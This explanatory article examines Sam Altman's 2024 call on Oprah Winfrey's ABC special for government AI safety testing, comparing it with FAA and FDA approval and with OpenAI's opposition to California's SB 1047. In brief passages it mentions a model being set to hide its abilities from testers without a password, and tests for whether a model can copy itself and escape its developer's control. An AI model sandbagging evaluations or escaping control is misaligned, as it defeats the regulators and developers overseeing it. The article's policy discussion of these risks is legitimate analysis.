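# Sam Altman on Oprah Winfrey's 2024 AI special: "safety testing" like aircraft or new medicines

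## What did Altman tell Oprah Winfrey, and how was it received?

On 12 September 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told Oprah Winfrey on American network television that government should start working out how to test AI systems for safety, as it does for aircraft and new medicines. Three weeks earlier OpenAI had formally opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Whether the two positions conflict depends a good deal on Altman's exact words, and he said less than some reports of the interview suggest.

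Altman co-founded OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. He was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, according to the biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). OpenAI builds frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies make. Models that were at the frontier in 2024 no longer are. Safety testing, or evaluation, checks whether a model can do serious harm or help people do it. The power to stop a release because of a test result has to come from a separate rule and an authority to enforce it.

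### The programme

Altman appeared on *AI and the Future of Us: An Oprah Winfrey Special*, which Winfrey's company Harpo Productions made for ABC. The network announced it on 29 August in Disney Entertainment Television's *Oprah Winfrey to Host New Primetime Special* (2024), scheduling it for 8:00 to 9:03 p.m. Eastern time, with streaming on Hulu the next day. The programme introduced AI to people who knew little about it. Winfrey also spoke to the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, the FBI director Christopher Wray, the novelist Marilynne Robinson and the YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, who gave demonstrations. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, warned about the risks. Winfrey had them on her podcast for a longer conversation in 2026, which the centre released as *Our AI Town Hall with Oprah Winfrey* (2026). A reviewer at the entertainment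 site Laughing Place estimated that each guest on the ABC special had about five minutes.

MediaPost's *Key Takeaways From Oprah Winfrey's AI Special*, the trade report with the fullest text of Altman's answers, dates the broadcast to 17 September. This is almost certainly a mistake. ABC's own announcement gives the 12th, as does an ABC News article from that day, *Oprah Winfrey discusses her experience using AI* (Najib and Dunn, 2024). A repeat doesn't explain the discrepancy, because ABC spent the evening of the 17th showing the season premiere of *Dancing with the Stars* and the first episode of a new drama, and TVmaze's *Ratings Roundup for the Week of September 15 2024* (2024) doesn't include the special among ABC's programmes for that week.

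The special drew a small audience. The TV Ratings Guide's *ABC Renew/Cancel Week 2* (2024) records a rating of 0.18 among adults aged 18 to 49, or 0.18 percent of Americans in that age group, which is very roughly a quarter of a million people. Winfrey's March special on weight loss had drawn 0.43, and the CBS reality show *Big Brother* drew 0.57 on the same night as the AI special. The 0.18 figure leaves out older viewers and anyone who watched later on Hulu, and the guide gives no total for all ages. Even so, a good share of the people who know Altman's remark probably read it, so the written versions are worth examining carefully.

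### The testing remark

Winfrey asked what role government should play as AI grows. MediaPost, working from a preview that ABC supplied, shortened and rephrased her question, so this is its sense and not its wording. Altman first said that a partnership between governments and the companies developing the technology was really important. He said an early task for government was to "start figuring out how to do safety testing of these systems", and compared this to the testing of aircraft, new medicines "or things like that". He noted in an aside that "this is now happening". He thought that if government and industry could "get good at that now", it would be easier to settle the exact regulatory framework later.

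On this wording, Altman wanted government to learn how to do safety testing. He did not say whether companies should have to submit their models, or what should happen to a model that did badly. He mentioned regulation once, as something for the future, and did not say what it should contain. His answer is consistent with a later law that makes tests mandatory and lets government block releases, and also with a law that does neither.

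The comparison is the only part of the remark that suggests Altman wanted more than testing. Regulators can keep aircraft and medicines out of use, and a viewer who knew this could reasonably have thought he wanted the same for AI. But he applied the comparison to testing, and people say "or things like that" when they are looking for an example, so the remark is weak evidence that he was proposing such a policy.

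The aside is harder to interpret. The obvious candidate is the agreement of late August 2024 under which OpenAI let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test its models. But the interview may have been taped before then, and ABC published no taping date. Winfrey told ABC News that her first conversation with Altman was also her first encounter with AI, and by the week of the broadcast she was telling the Washington Post that she used it for everything. Some time had evidently passed, though it could have been days or weeks. Altman may have been referring to the agreement, the negotiations behind it or government work on testing more generally. In each case, he was partly describing something already under way, which makes the remark a milder demand.

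After the broadcast, the business news site Quartz printed a slightly different version. It has "we need to do" where MediaPost has "to do", and it stops at "new medicines". Perhaps the broadcast differed from the preview, or one of the outlets edited the sentence. The differences don't matter here, because both versions keep the words about figuring out how to test.

The larger change comes in Quartz's summary of the quotation, in which Altman called for more testing of AI and said that the next step was for the government to start carrying out safety tests. Altman had spoken of the government figuring out how to test, which implies that it doesn't yet have a reliable method. The summary implies that it has one and has been slow to use it, so Altman sounds closer to asking for an inspection regime than he was. Quartz also left out his follow-on about the regulatory framework, the plainest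 sign that he thought rules could wait until the testing was good. Still, even this stronger paraphrase doesn't call for compulsory tests or government approval before release, which readers could only infer from the comparison with aircraft and medicines.

### His other answers on government

Altman said OpenAI spoke with many people in the executive branch and fairly regularly with dozens in Congress, and that he personally talked to someone in government every few days. According to MediaPost, he listed the topics of these conversations, starting with what the United States must do to lead in AI, how to build enough data centres, and chips and where they are made as a matter of geopolitical strategy. He then named safety and how the government should test AI, followed by cooperation with other governments, the economic effects of AI and the government's own use of it.

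Testing was one item on a long agenda, and much of the rest concerned the growth of the industry and America's place in it. Later accounts left this out. Quartz quoted the line about talking to someone every few days directly after the testing remark, without his list of topics. Book and Film Globe's review *Oprah Meets AI* went further, saying that Altman talked to officials every few days to mitigate the threats from AI. Some of the conversations were no doubt about that, but by his own account others were about data centres.

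Winfrey also asked whether AI was growing and evolving too quickly. Altman answered indirectly, with a hypothetical. He said that if OpenAI made a system that was better at AI research than the whole of OpenAI, and someone could push a button and tell it to improve very fast, that would be an example of moving too fast. The example reflects a common worry in the field that an AI able to do AI research could improve itself faster than people could check the results. Altman did not say whether the pace of 2024 was acceptable, or who should stop anyone from pushing the button.

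Wray, the FBI director, was also vague about the law. When Winfrey asked him what Congress should do, he said he would probably leave legislating to the legislators, and added that the law had to some degree fallen behind the technology. Similarly, the Laughing Place reviewer noted that elsewhere in the hour two interviewees were frightened of unregulated AI, but saw no clear goal for regulating it.

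### Reception

Most of the hostile commentary on the special came before anyone outside the production had watched it. ABC announced the guests on a Thursday, and by the weekend critics of the AI industry were objecting to them. On 31 August the technology writer Anil Dash published *How Oprah will screw up the AI story* (Dash, 2024), a list of predictions about the programme, which he openly said he had not seen. He expected it to treat AI as a handful of recent commercial products, mostly ones in which Altman and Gates had a financial interest, and to leave out organised labour and whether people had consented to the use of their data. He concluded that Winfrey was making a commercial for AI vendors.

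Ars Technica gathered similar complaints in a report that Slashdot's *Oprah's Upcoming AI Television Special Sparks Outrage Among Tech Critics* excerpts at length. The author Brian Merchant called the programme an "extended sales pitch" for an industry whose fortunes were flagging. Karla Ortiz, an artist who was suing several AI companies, worried that many viewers would get their first information about generative AI from people with a stake in the business. Ed Zitron, a public relations consultant and frequent critic of AI, thought Brownlee should be ashamed of taking part.

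John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, replied on 4 September that these critics were judging a programme by its guest list, and that the list included obvious sceptics. He was right that nobody had yet seen how Winfrey handled her guests, but Ortiz's point about vested interests did not depend on that, and the presence of Harris and Raskin does not resolve it.

Dash, Merchant, Ortiz and Zitron all wrote before the broadcast, so they could not have been reacting to Altman's remark about testing. They objected to the choice of speakers. Dash came closest to the subject when he predicted that the programme would not mention any legal or moral duty to make commercial software that works reliably. Altman did bring up testing, which Dash had not foreseen, but he did not mention such a duty.

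Winfrey's own doubts also reached the public before the programme did, but she had already interviewed Altman when she voiced them. In a Washington Post interview, reported in an earlier Quartz article, she said she had little faith that lawmakers would regulate AI before it was too late, and hoped that her conversation with Altman would "be an alert". She compared AI to cars, fearing that it could do much damage before people decided it needed a seat belt and speed limits. On the morning of the broadcast she told ABC News that the country should get ahead of the problem and not wait until AI had damaged many lives. Najib and Dunn also report that she wanted to avoid a repeat of what had happened with social media. She was not commenting on Altman's remark in either interview, but her comparison was rather different from his, because cars went on sale long before the safety rules arrived,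 whereas regulators now examine aircraft and new medicines first.

Two reviews published after the broadcast dealt with Altman's manner more than his policy, and neither discussed the proposal on testing. That night, Laughing Place complained that he and Gates gave "vague non-answers" when Winfrey raised people's fears. Book and Film Globe rejected the criticism made before the broadcast, saying that Winfrey put tough questions to Altman in particular and called him perhaps the most dangerous man in the world, a description he disliked. The reviews conflict less than they seem to, since Laughing Place wrote mainly about the answers and Book and Film Globe about the questions.

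Quartz contrasted Altman's call for testing with OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which researched the existential dangers of AI. OpenAI had said that its other research efforts would absorb the work. The closure is fairly weak evidence of inconsistency, because a company can close an internal research group and still want government to test its products. If it is doing less of its own checking, the case for outside testers gets stronger. The closure does affect how far to trust Altman when he recommends them. Quartz could have made a more direct comparison that week, between the remark and OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, which former employees had already answered in public, but it mentioned neither the letter nor the bill.

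## What would it mean to test AI like aircraft or medicines?

In the US, companies do most of the testing of aircraft and new medicines, though a viewer could easily have concluded from Altman's answer that the government does it. Manufacturers fly their own prototypes and drug companies run their own trials. A federal agency sets the terms and checks the results, and nobody can sell the product until that agency agrees. If the comparison were applied literally to AI, companies like OpenAI would still do most of the testing, but a government agency would make the final decision on a release.

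Two kinds of rule could give government that decision. Pre-release approval bars a company from selling or releasing a product until a public authority approves it. Licensing regulates the company more than the product, by requiring it to hold a permit to build or release certain systems. The authority can withdraw the permit.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an aircraft design before a manufacturer can put it on the market. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. After the manufacturer has presented its design and applied, the FAA settles the "certification basis", the set of rules that the aircraft must meet. If existing rules don't fit a novel design, the agency can add special conditions, grant an exemption or accept an alternative that is equally safe. The manufacturer then drafts a plan for each regulation, stating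 whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA decides what will count as acceptable.

The manufacturer runs the ground and flight tests and supplies detailed engineering data. FAA staff inspect the prototypes, oversee the test flights and check the findings for each part and for the whole aircraft. If the design complies, the agency approves it by issuing a type certificate. A separate production certificate lets the manufacturer build the aircraft in quantity. This certificate resembles a licence because it concerns the company's factories and quality control.

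The FAA's power to refuse a certificate is limited. Under Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, in the eCFR, a manufacturer is entitled to its certificate once it has submitted the design, test reports and calculations and the FAA has found that they meet the requirements. The agency therefore bases a refusal largely on a standard that both sides knew beforehand.

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, and the agency also delegates some of the checking to qualified people at the manufacturers, as federal law allows. The FAA says this is not self-certification, because it supervises those people and stays directly involved with anything novel. Certifying a new aircraft type still takes five to nine years. Manufacturers have long complained about the pace, according to AeroXplorer (2026), and in June 2026 the FAA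 announced that it would start revising the rules to shorten the process.

A manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft design needs new approval, which covers both the change and its effect on the original design, according to the FAA's *Amended Type Certificate*. This typically takes three to five years. The Boeing 737 MAX, an amended version of an older 737, took about five, from January 2012 to March 2017, and FAA experts tested its flight-control software, MCAS, in the air. That software then contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. *Certified Safe* (2024), Salvador's study of approval rules for AI, recounts that Boeing had covered up what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. An approval system can evidently fail when the company controls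 the information, but the FAA could still ground the aircraft without Boeing's consent.

### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on companies even more heavily. Its drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, though it does some limited research on standards. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then in a series of trials on people. The FDA generally expects two well-designed clinical trials, because a single positive result could be due to chance. Its physicians, statisticians and chemists then examine all the company's data, as the FDA's *Step 4* describes, and decide whether to approve the drug. They aim to finish within ten months, or six for a priority drug, but their review starts only after the trials, which usually take years.

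The FDA also sets the standard a drug must meet, and applying it takes judgement. A drug's benefits must outweigh its risks for the patients it is intended for, so reviewers may accept serious side effects in the only treatment for a fatal disease but reject them in a remedy for something mild. Approval can come with conditions, such as a plan for managing a particular risk. The FDA sometimes approves a promising drug early, on indirect evidence, and requires further trials once it is on sale. If these don't confirm the benefit, the agency may withdraw its approval. A company also needs permission before making major changes to an approved drug's formula or manufacture.

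### What existed for AI in September 2024

AI had nothing like either system when Altman spoke to Winfrey. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements. The announcement mentions no standard that a model had to meet and no power to delay a release.

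Altman welcomed the agreement on X the same day, in a post that LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Agreement With US AI Safety Institute* (2024) reproduces. He was happy about the "pre-release testing of our future models", and thought it important "that this happens at the national level". He said there were many reasons for this but named none, adding only that the US needed to continue to lead. One reply asked what he would do if the government told him not to release a model, which the agreement would have allowed him to release anyway. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* took the post as a dig at SB 1047, and pointed out that the California bill, unlike a voluntary memorandum, would impose penalties for violations.

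Altman didn't name this agreement when he told Winfrey that testing was "now happening", but if he was referring to it, the testers had no power of approval.

The arrangement has since grown and is still voluntary. The institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), expanded its testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that a federal review can now give officials up to 30 days with a model before release.

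Suppose a test shows that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Under rules like the FAA's, the certification basis would include a requirement about biological weapons, and the company would have agreed beforehand on how to test for it. The model would fail, and however good it was at everything else, the public could not use it until the company had added safeguards and the model had passed a repeat of the test.

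An agency that worked like the FDA would also ask what the model was good for, and for whom. It might refuse approval, or allow only vetted medical researchers to use the model, on condition that the company checked who was using it.

Under the August 2024 agreement, the institute would tell OpenAI about the result and suggest improvements, and OpenAI would decide whether to release the model. It might well hold the model back, since its reputation would be at stake and federal officials would know of the danger, but the agreement would not require it to. The government can also use other powers. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models to keep foreigners from using them, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company briefly had to disable both. Such controls are a blunt substitute for an approval system, and they give companies no published test to prepare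 for.

### Altman's earlier versions of the idea

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, sixteen months before the ABC special, Altman had asked for much more than testing. Senator John Kennedy asked three witnesses what rules they would make, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* records Altman's reply. He would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He would also set "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and require audits by independent experts. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business, Altman said it clearly should.

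This combined licensing with pre-release approval, which is close to what the aircraft comparison implies. But he had future systems in mind, and told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing scheme. He was more guarded in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he asked government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", because a company can register a model without anyone's permission. The comparison with medicines came from another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread release. Days later, according to the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect and test the most capable systems and restrict their deployment.

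By May 2024 Altman was warier, and said on All-In, a podcast hosted by four technology investors, that most of the Californian proposals he had seen concerned him, as did the prospect of every state regulating AI separately. He still wanted an international agency to look at the most powerful systems and ensure "reasonable safety testing". When a host objected that the burden would be too great for start-ups, he said he would be fine with covering only models trained on computers that cost more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion. He also thought government could get this wrong by doing "even a little too much".

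Altman used the example of aeroplanes when a host complained about bills that would let officials audit a model's code and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before allowing its release. He said he favoured an agency over detailed legislation because whatever lawmakers wrote would be wrong in 12 months. He added that an aeroplane goes through safety tests before certification, and that this is different from reading all of a company's code.

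Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman* separates the speakers and attributes the next line, about reviewing a model's output and not its inner workings, to a host. The line looks like Altman's in All-In's *In conversation with Sam Altman* because the transcript there has no speaker labels. Altman accepts the host's point and soon afterwards asks for "safety testing on the outputs" of models that might design a biological weapon or improve themselves. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says the AI revolution should face regulations* also attributes the case for an agency and the comparison with aeroplanes to him.

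Altman's aviation comparison was only half right, because the FAA reviews an aircraft's design, engineering data and prototypes as well as testing it. An AI inspector who did the same would examine how the company trained the model and what safeguards it built in, as well as how the model answered questions. Altman's preference for an agency fits the comparison better, because the FAA can write special conditions for a novel design without waiting for Congress. But Congress had to give the FAA its power to refuse approval, and Altman did not say on the podcast whether his international agency could do the same. In 2025 he openly rejected prior approval.

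### Does the comparison hold up?

Salvador's *Certified Safe*, published a month before the ABC special, makes a detailed case for taking the comparison literally. It lists Altman as a supporter of regulatory approval because of his Senate testimony. Under this proposal, a company would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. Once the model was ready, the company would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since also made a proposal modeled on the FAA.

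The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which Salvador both responds to and draws on. They argue that approval works best where regulators have large samples and well-defined risks, which frontier AI lacks.

One problem is that these models are general-purpose. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, but the same AI model writes school essays, fixes software and answers questions about virology, and no set of trials could cover all of that. Defenders of approval can reply that a regulator needs to test only for a list of dangerous abilities, as Altman suggested to the Senate. Salvador would also have the regulator specify how a company may deploy each model. This seems a good answer for dangers that somebody has thought of, but a weaker one for the rest, whereas a drug trial sometimes reveals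 side effects that nobody was looking for.

Models also change after release. Altman told the All-In hosts that he expected AI systems to improve fairly continuously. If every update needed something like an amended type certificate, the model would be obsolete before it was approved. Even a ten-month drug review seems slow when, as Salvador notes, newer models overtake the best ones every year. Salvador proposes that the regulator start work before training and continue after release. Small updates could presumably skip a full review, but someone would have to decide which updates counted as small.

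Someone would also have to check that the model in public use was the one that passed. A company could submit one model and deploy another, or set a model to hide its abilities from anyone without a password. Salvador concedes that regulators can't yet reliably detect this, and recommends hardware checks and protection for whistleblowers. He also accepts that tests of models can be unreliable and that experiments on a model are harder to observe than a test flight, so he would have the regulator repeat a secret sample of those experiments. Carpenter and Ezell note, more hopefully, that drug companies behave well in front of the FDA because their profits depend on future approvals.

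The hardest problem is the lack of an agreed pass mark. The FAA requires that the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast in a commercial space launch be no more than 0.0001, or one per 10,000 launches on average. Nobody can confidently calculate such a figure for an AI model. Defenders reply that regulators could require companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and could gather the missing data by studying models in closed test environments. The FDA's practice gives this some support, since the agency weighs benefits against risks without a single fixed number. But FDA reviewers can rely on effects measured in patients, while an AI regulator would often have only estimates of disasters that have never happened.

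Altman told Winfrey that he wanted government to get good at testing first and settle the regulatory framework later. With medicines, the power to refuse a drug came before much of the testing that people now associate with them. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, although the FDA had only 60 days to object and no power to check whether drugs worked. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA more time and required companies to test whether their drugs worked. Altman's order may suit AI better because nobody has a dependable test for some of its worst risks, whereas in 1937 a laboratory found the poison as soon as it was asked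 to look.

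## Did OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 contradict him?

SB 1047 reversed the order that Altman recommended to Winfrey, because it would have given AI companies legal duties while government was still learning how to test their models. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024, and it was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature or veto when the ABC special aired. Quartz had not compared Altman's call for regulation with OpenAI's opposition to the bill, but TechBriefly (2024) wrote the next day that the opposition had raised some scepticism about his call. Two former OpenAI employees had already accused him of inconsistency in August.

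### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also applied to any model made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that built a product on somebody else's model had no duties as a developer unless its fine-tuning met both thresholds. From 2027 a state agency would set the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

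The bill dealt with "critical harms", including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person doing the same thing would be committing a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

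Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to promptly halt its training and shut down every copy under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it was following the protocol. It had to publish a redacted copy, and the state's attorney general could request the full one.

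Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained, but it made that judgement itself. It had up to 30 days after release to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The public could therefore be using a model for a month before any state official read the results.

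From 2026 an outside auditor would check the company's compliance every year. The company would have to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. It could not stop or punish employees, contractors or unpaid safety advisers for taking concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said she had helped add these protections because industry insiders felt muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI told The Markup that it had removed the terms that barred departing employees from disparaging it.

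The attorney general could sue for penalties or damages, or seek an injunction before any harm had happened. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the main threshold, that is about $10 million and then $30 million. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) gave a figure of $50,000 for a first violation, but in the final text this applied to auditors and to companies that rent out large computing clusters.

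A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations on computing thresholds and audits, and its guidance on preventing harm. Neither the board nor any other state body would have tested or approved models. A company could have released a model unless the state persuaded a court to stop it, so on this point the bill required far less than the approval systems for aircraft and medicines.

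Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported SB 1047, called it the "bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They pointed out that it had no licensing, required no government permission and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. They also used Altman's comparison five weeks before the ABC special aired. They wrote that aeroplanes and drugs had become safe through deliberate effort by industry and governments, and cited Boeing as a warning against self-regulation. That warning is slightly at odds with their support for a bill that left the testing to companies, but they presented the bill as a first step.

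### OpenAI's four arguments

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company supported the bill's goal of safe development and deployment but argued that California was the wrong government to pursue it.

Kwon's main argument concerned national security. The bill dealt with weapons of mass destruction but left enforcement to the attorney general and a state board. Kwon thought federal agencies should manage such risks because they had the expertise, and he named the US AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies. This is a good argument against California running its own tests for biological weapons, because those tests need classified knowledge. It is weaker against SB 1047, because the companies would have run the tests, and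 both they and the state would have had to consider the federal institute's guidance.

He added that if states competed with Washington for scarce specialists, both would have less expertise available. The attorney general would have needed people who could find flaws in a safety protocol. But Wiener had already amended the bill to remove a proposed Frontier Model Division, which would probably have needed the most specialists.

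Kwon also warned of a patchwork of state laws. An article in Lawfare argues more fully that when one state regulates how companies develop models, and not just how people use them, the effects are likely to be national, so Congress should take over. This seems right in principle. A company generally trains one frontier model for the whole country, and conflicting state rules about training would be harder to manage than conflicting rules about hiring software. Still, SB 1047 would have been the first law of its kind in the US, so it would not have created a patchwork by itself. The bill also stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted (overrode) it.

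The last argument was that companies would leave. Kwon quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. Wiener told reporters that this was a "tired argument", since the bill covered any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. That answers the threat to move but not quite the threat to withhold models, although Bengio and colleagues thought it absurd that large companies would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid basic safety measures.

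Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's broader complaint that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is nearly true. Kwon mentioned the protocols, the attorney general and the board, but he objected to the state's involvement in national security. He never claimed that a particular duty was unworkable or too expensive.

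Kwon proposed federal measures instead of SB 1047. OpenAI had endorsed S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing. OpenAI also supported a bill on access to research computing and another on AI education. Kwon suggested that states could deal with matters like deepfakes and bias in hiring, or help build data centres. The endorsement of S. 4178 is good evidence that OpenAI wanted the government to have a testing body. But as Kwon described them, none of the three federal bills would have required OpenAI to do anything before releasing a model.

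### The replies from AI company staff

A day after Kwon's letter, William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy there, accused Altman of inconsistency. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and legislative leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, citing, among other things, a release of GPT-4 in India that broke OpenAI's internal safety procedures.

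Their best argument was that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The bill would mainly have forced it to show the public that it was keeping those promises, and held it accountable if it wasn't. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that OpenAI's opposition was "in some sense" a betrayal of the 2022 plan, in which OpenAI and others in the industry meant voluntary commitments to become a template for legislation.

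Evidence from a rival company partly supports them, since Anthropic (2024) listed OpenAI among the developers that had already adopted safety frameworks similar to the protocols in the bill. But a company can change its own framework, which makes it a lighter burden than one a court can enforce. Neither letter shows that OpenAI had agreed to compulsory annual audits or to the bill's penalties.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter (*Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2024). In the letter, Kwon explains why OpenAI wanted federal rules but doesn't mention Altman's Senate testimony, which Saunders and Kokotajlo had used as evidence against him.

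In September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed the bill. In their statement, in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, they called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models can cause severe harm. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, signed it. The signatories were a small fraction of the four companies' staff, but they were well placed to judge whether companies could do the testing, and Kwon had not denied that companies could.

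### Anthropic's different approach

Anthropic shared many of OpenAI's worries but handled them differently. Some weeks before Kwon's letter, it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and the legislature adopted many of its changes. The changes removed the Frontier Model Division and much of the state's power to act before harm had occurred. On 21 August, the day of Kwon's letter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain.

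He still objected that the attorney general's power to seek injunctions could lead to overreach, that the auditing rules were ambiguous, that companies had too little time to report incidents, and that people might abuse the whistleblower protections. But he expected companies like his own to be able to manage the burden. He also agreed with Kwon that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

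Amodei also drew a comparison with aerospace, writing that detailed rules often work in mature industries like it and might suit AI in as little as two or three years, once companies had established good practice. This is close to what Altman told Winfrey, so a company could evidently hold that view and still conclude that SB 1047 was worth having in the meantime.

Anthropic's approach weakened the bill, and Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes. But OpenAI had the same opportunity to seek changes, since Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, and his letter did not ask for any amendments.

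### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Wiener's office reported the votes as 49–15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29–9 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). An encyclopaedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists them as 48–16 and 30–9, perhaps because members changed or added votes afterwards. The bill passed comfortably on either count, but its opponents included powerful Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that it still had substantial problems after the August amendments.

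Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

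The first objection is consistent with the bill's text, because the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch. The second is less convincing. The bill's duties did apply to the whole model, but they concerned mass casualties and comparable disasters, and the same model can help with both homework and a weapon.

Newsom's veto is poor evidence that OpenAI's main argument, for federal regulation, persuaded him. He shared Kwon's concern for innovation, but he wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor could have raised his criticisms while there was time to change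 the bill. He added that voluntary commitments are not enforceable, and that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

### Does the charge hold?

Altman's television remark is the weakest evidence that he contradicted himself. SB 1047 would not have set up government testing, so he could want such testing and still oppose the bill. OpenAI also supported government testing that August, when it backed S. 4178 and agreed to let the federal institute test its models.

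Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he called for licensing and compulsory tests, is much harder to reconcile with Kwon's letter. Someone who favours that stronger system needs a good reason to oppose a law that makes companies write a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. Altman could reply that he meant future systems, but the bill's supporters had those in mind too, and Bengio and colleagues wrote of the risks from "the next generation of AI".

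The remaining argument, for federal regulation, does have precedent in Altman's remarks on All-In in May and his welcome for the federal testing agreement in August. A year later, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* said that the company had consistently argued for federal guidelines. A company's account of its own consistency is weak evidence, but the statements from 2024 support it. So does the comparison with aircraft and medicines, since the FAA and the FDA are federal agencies and few people would want each state to certify aeroplanes separately.

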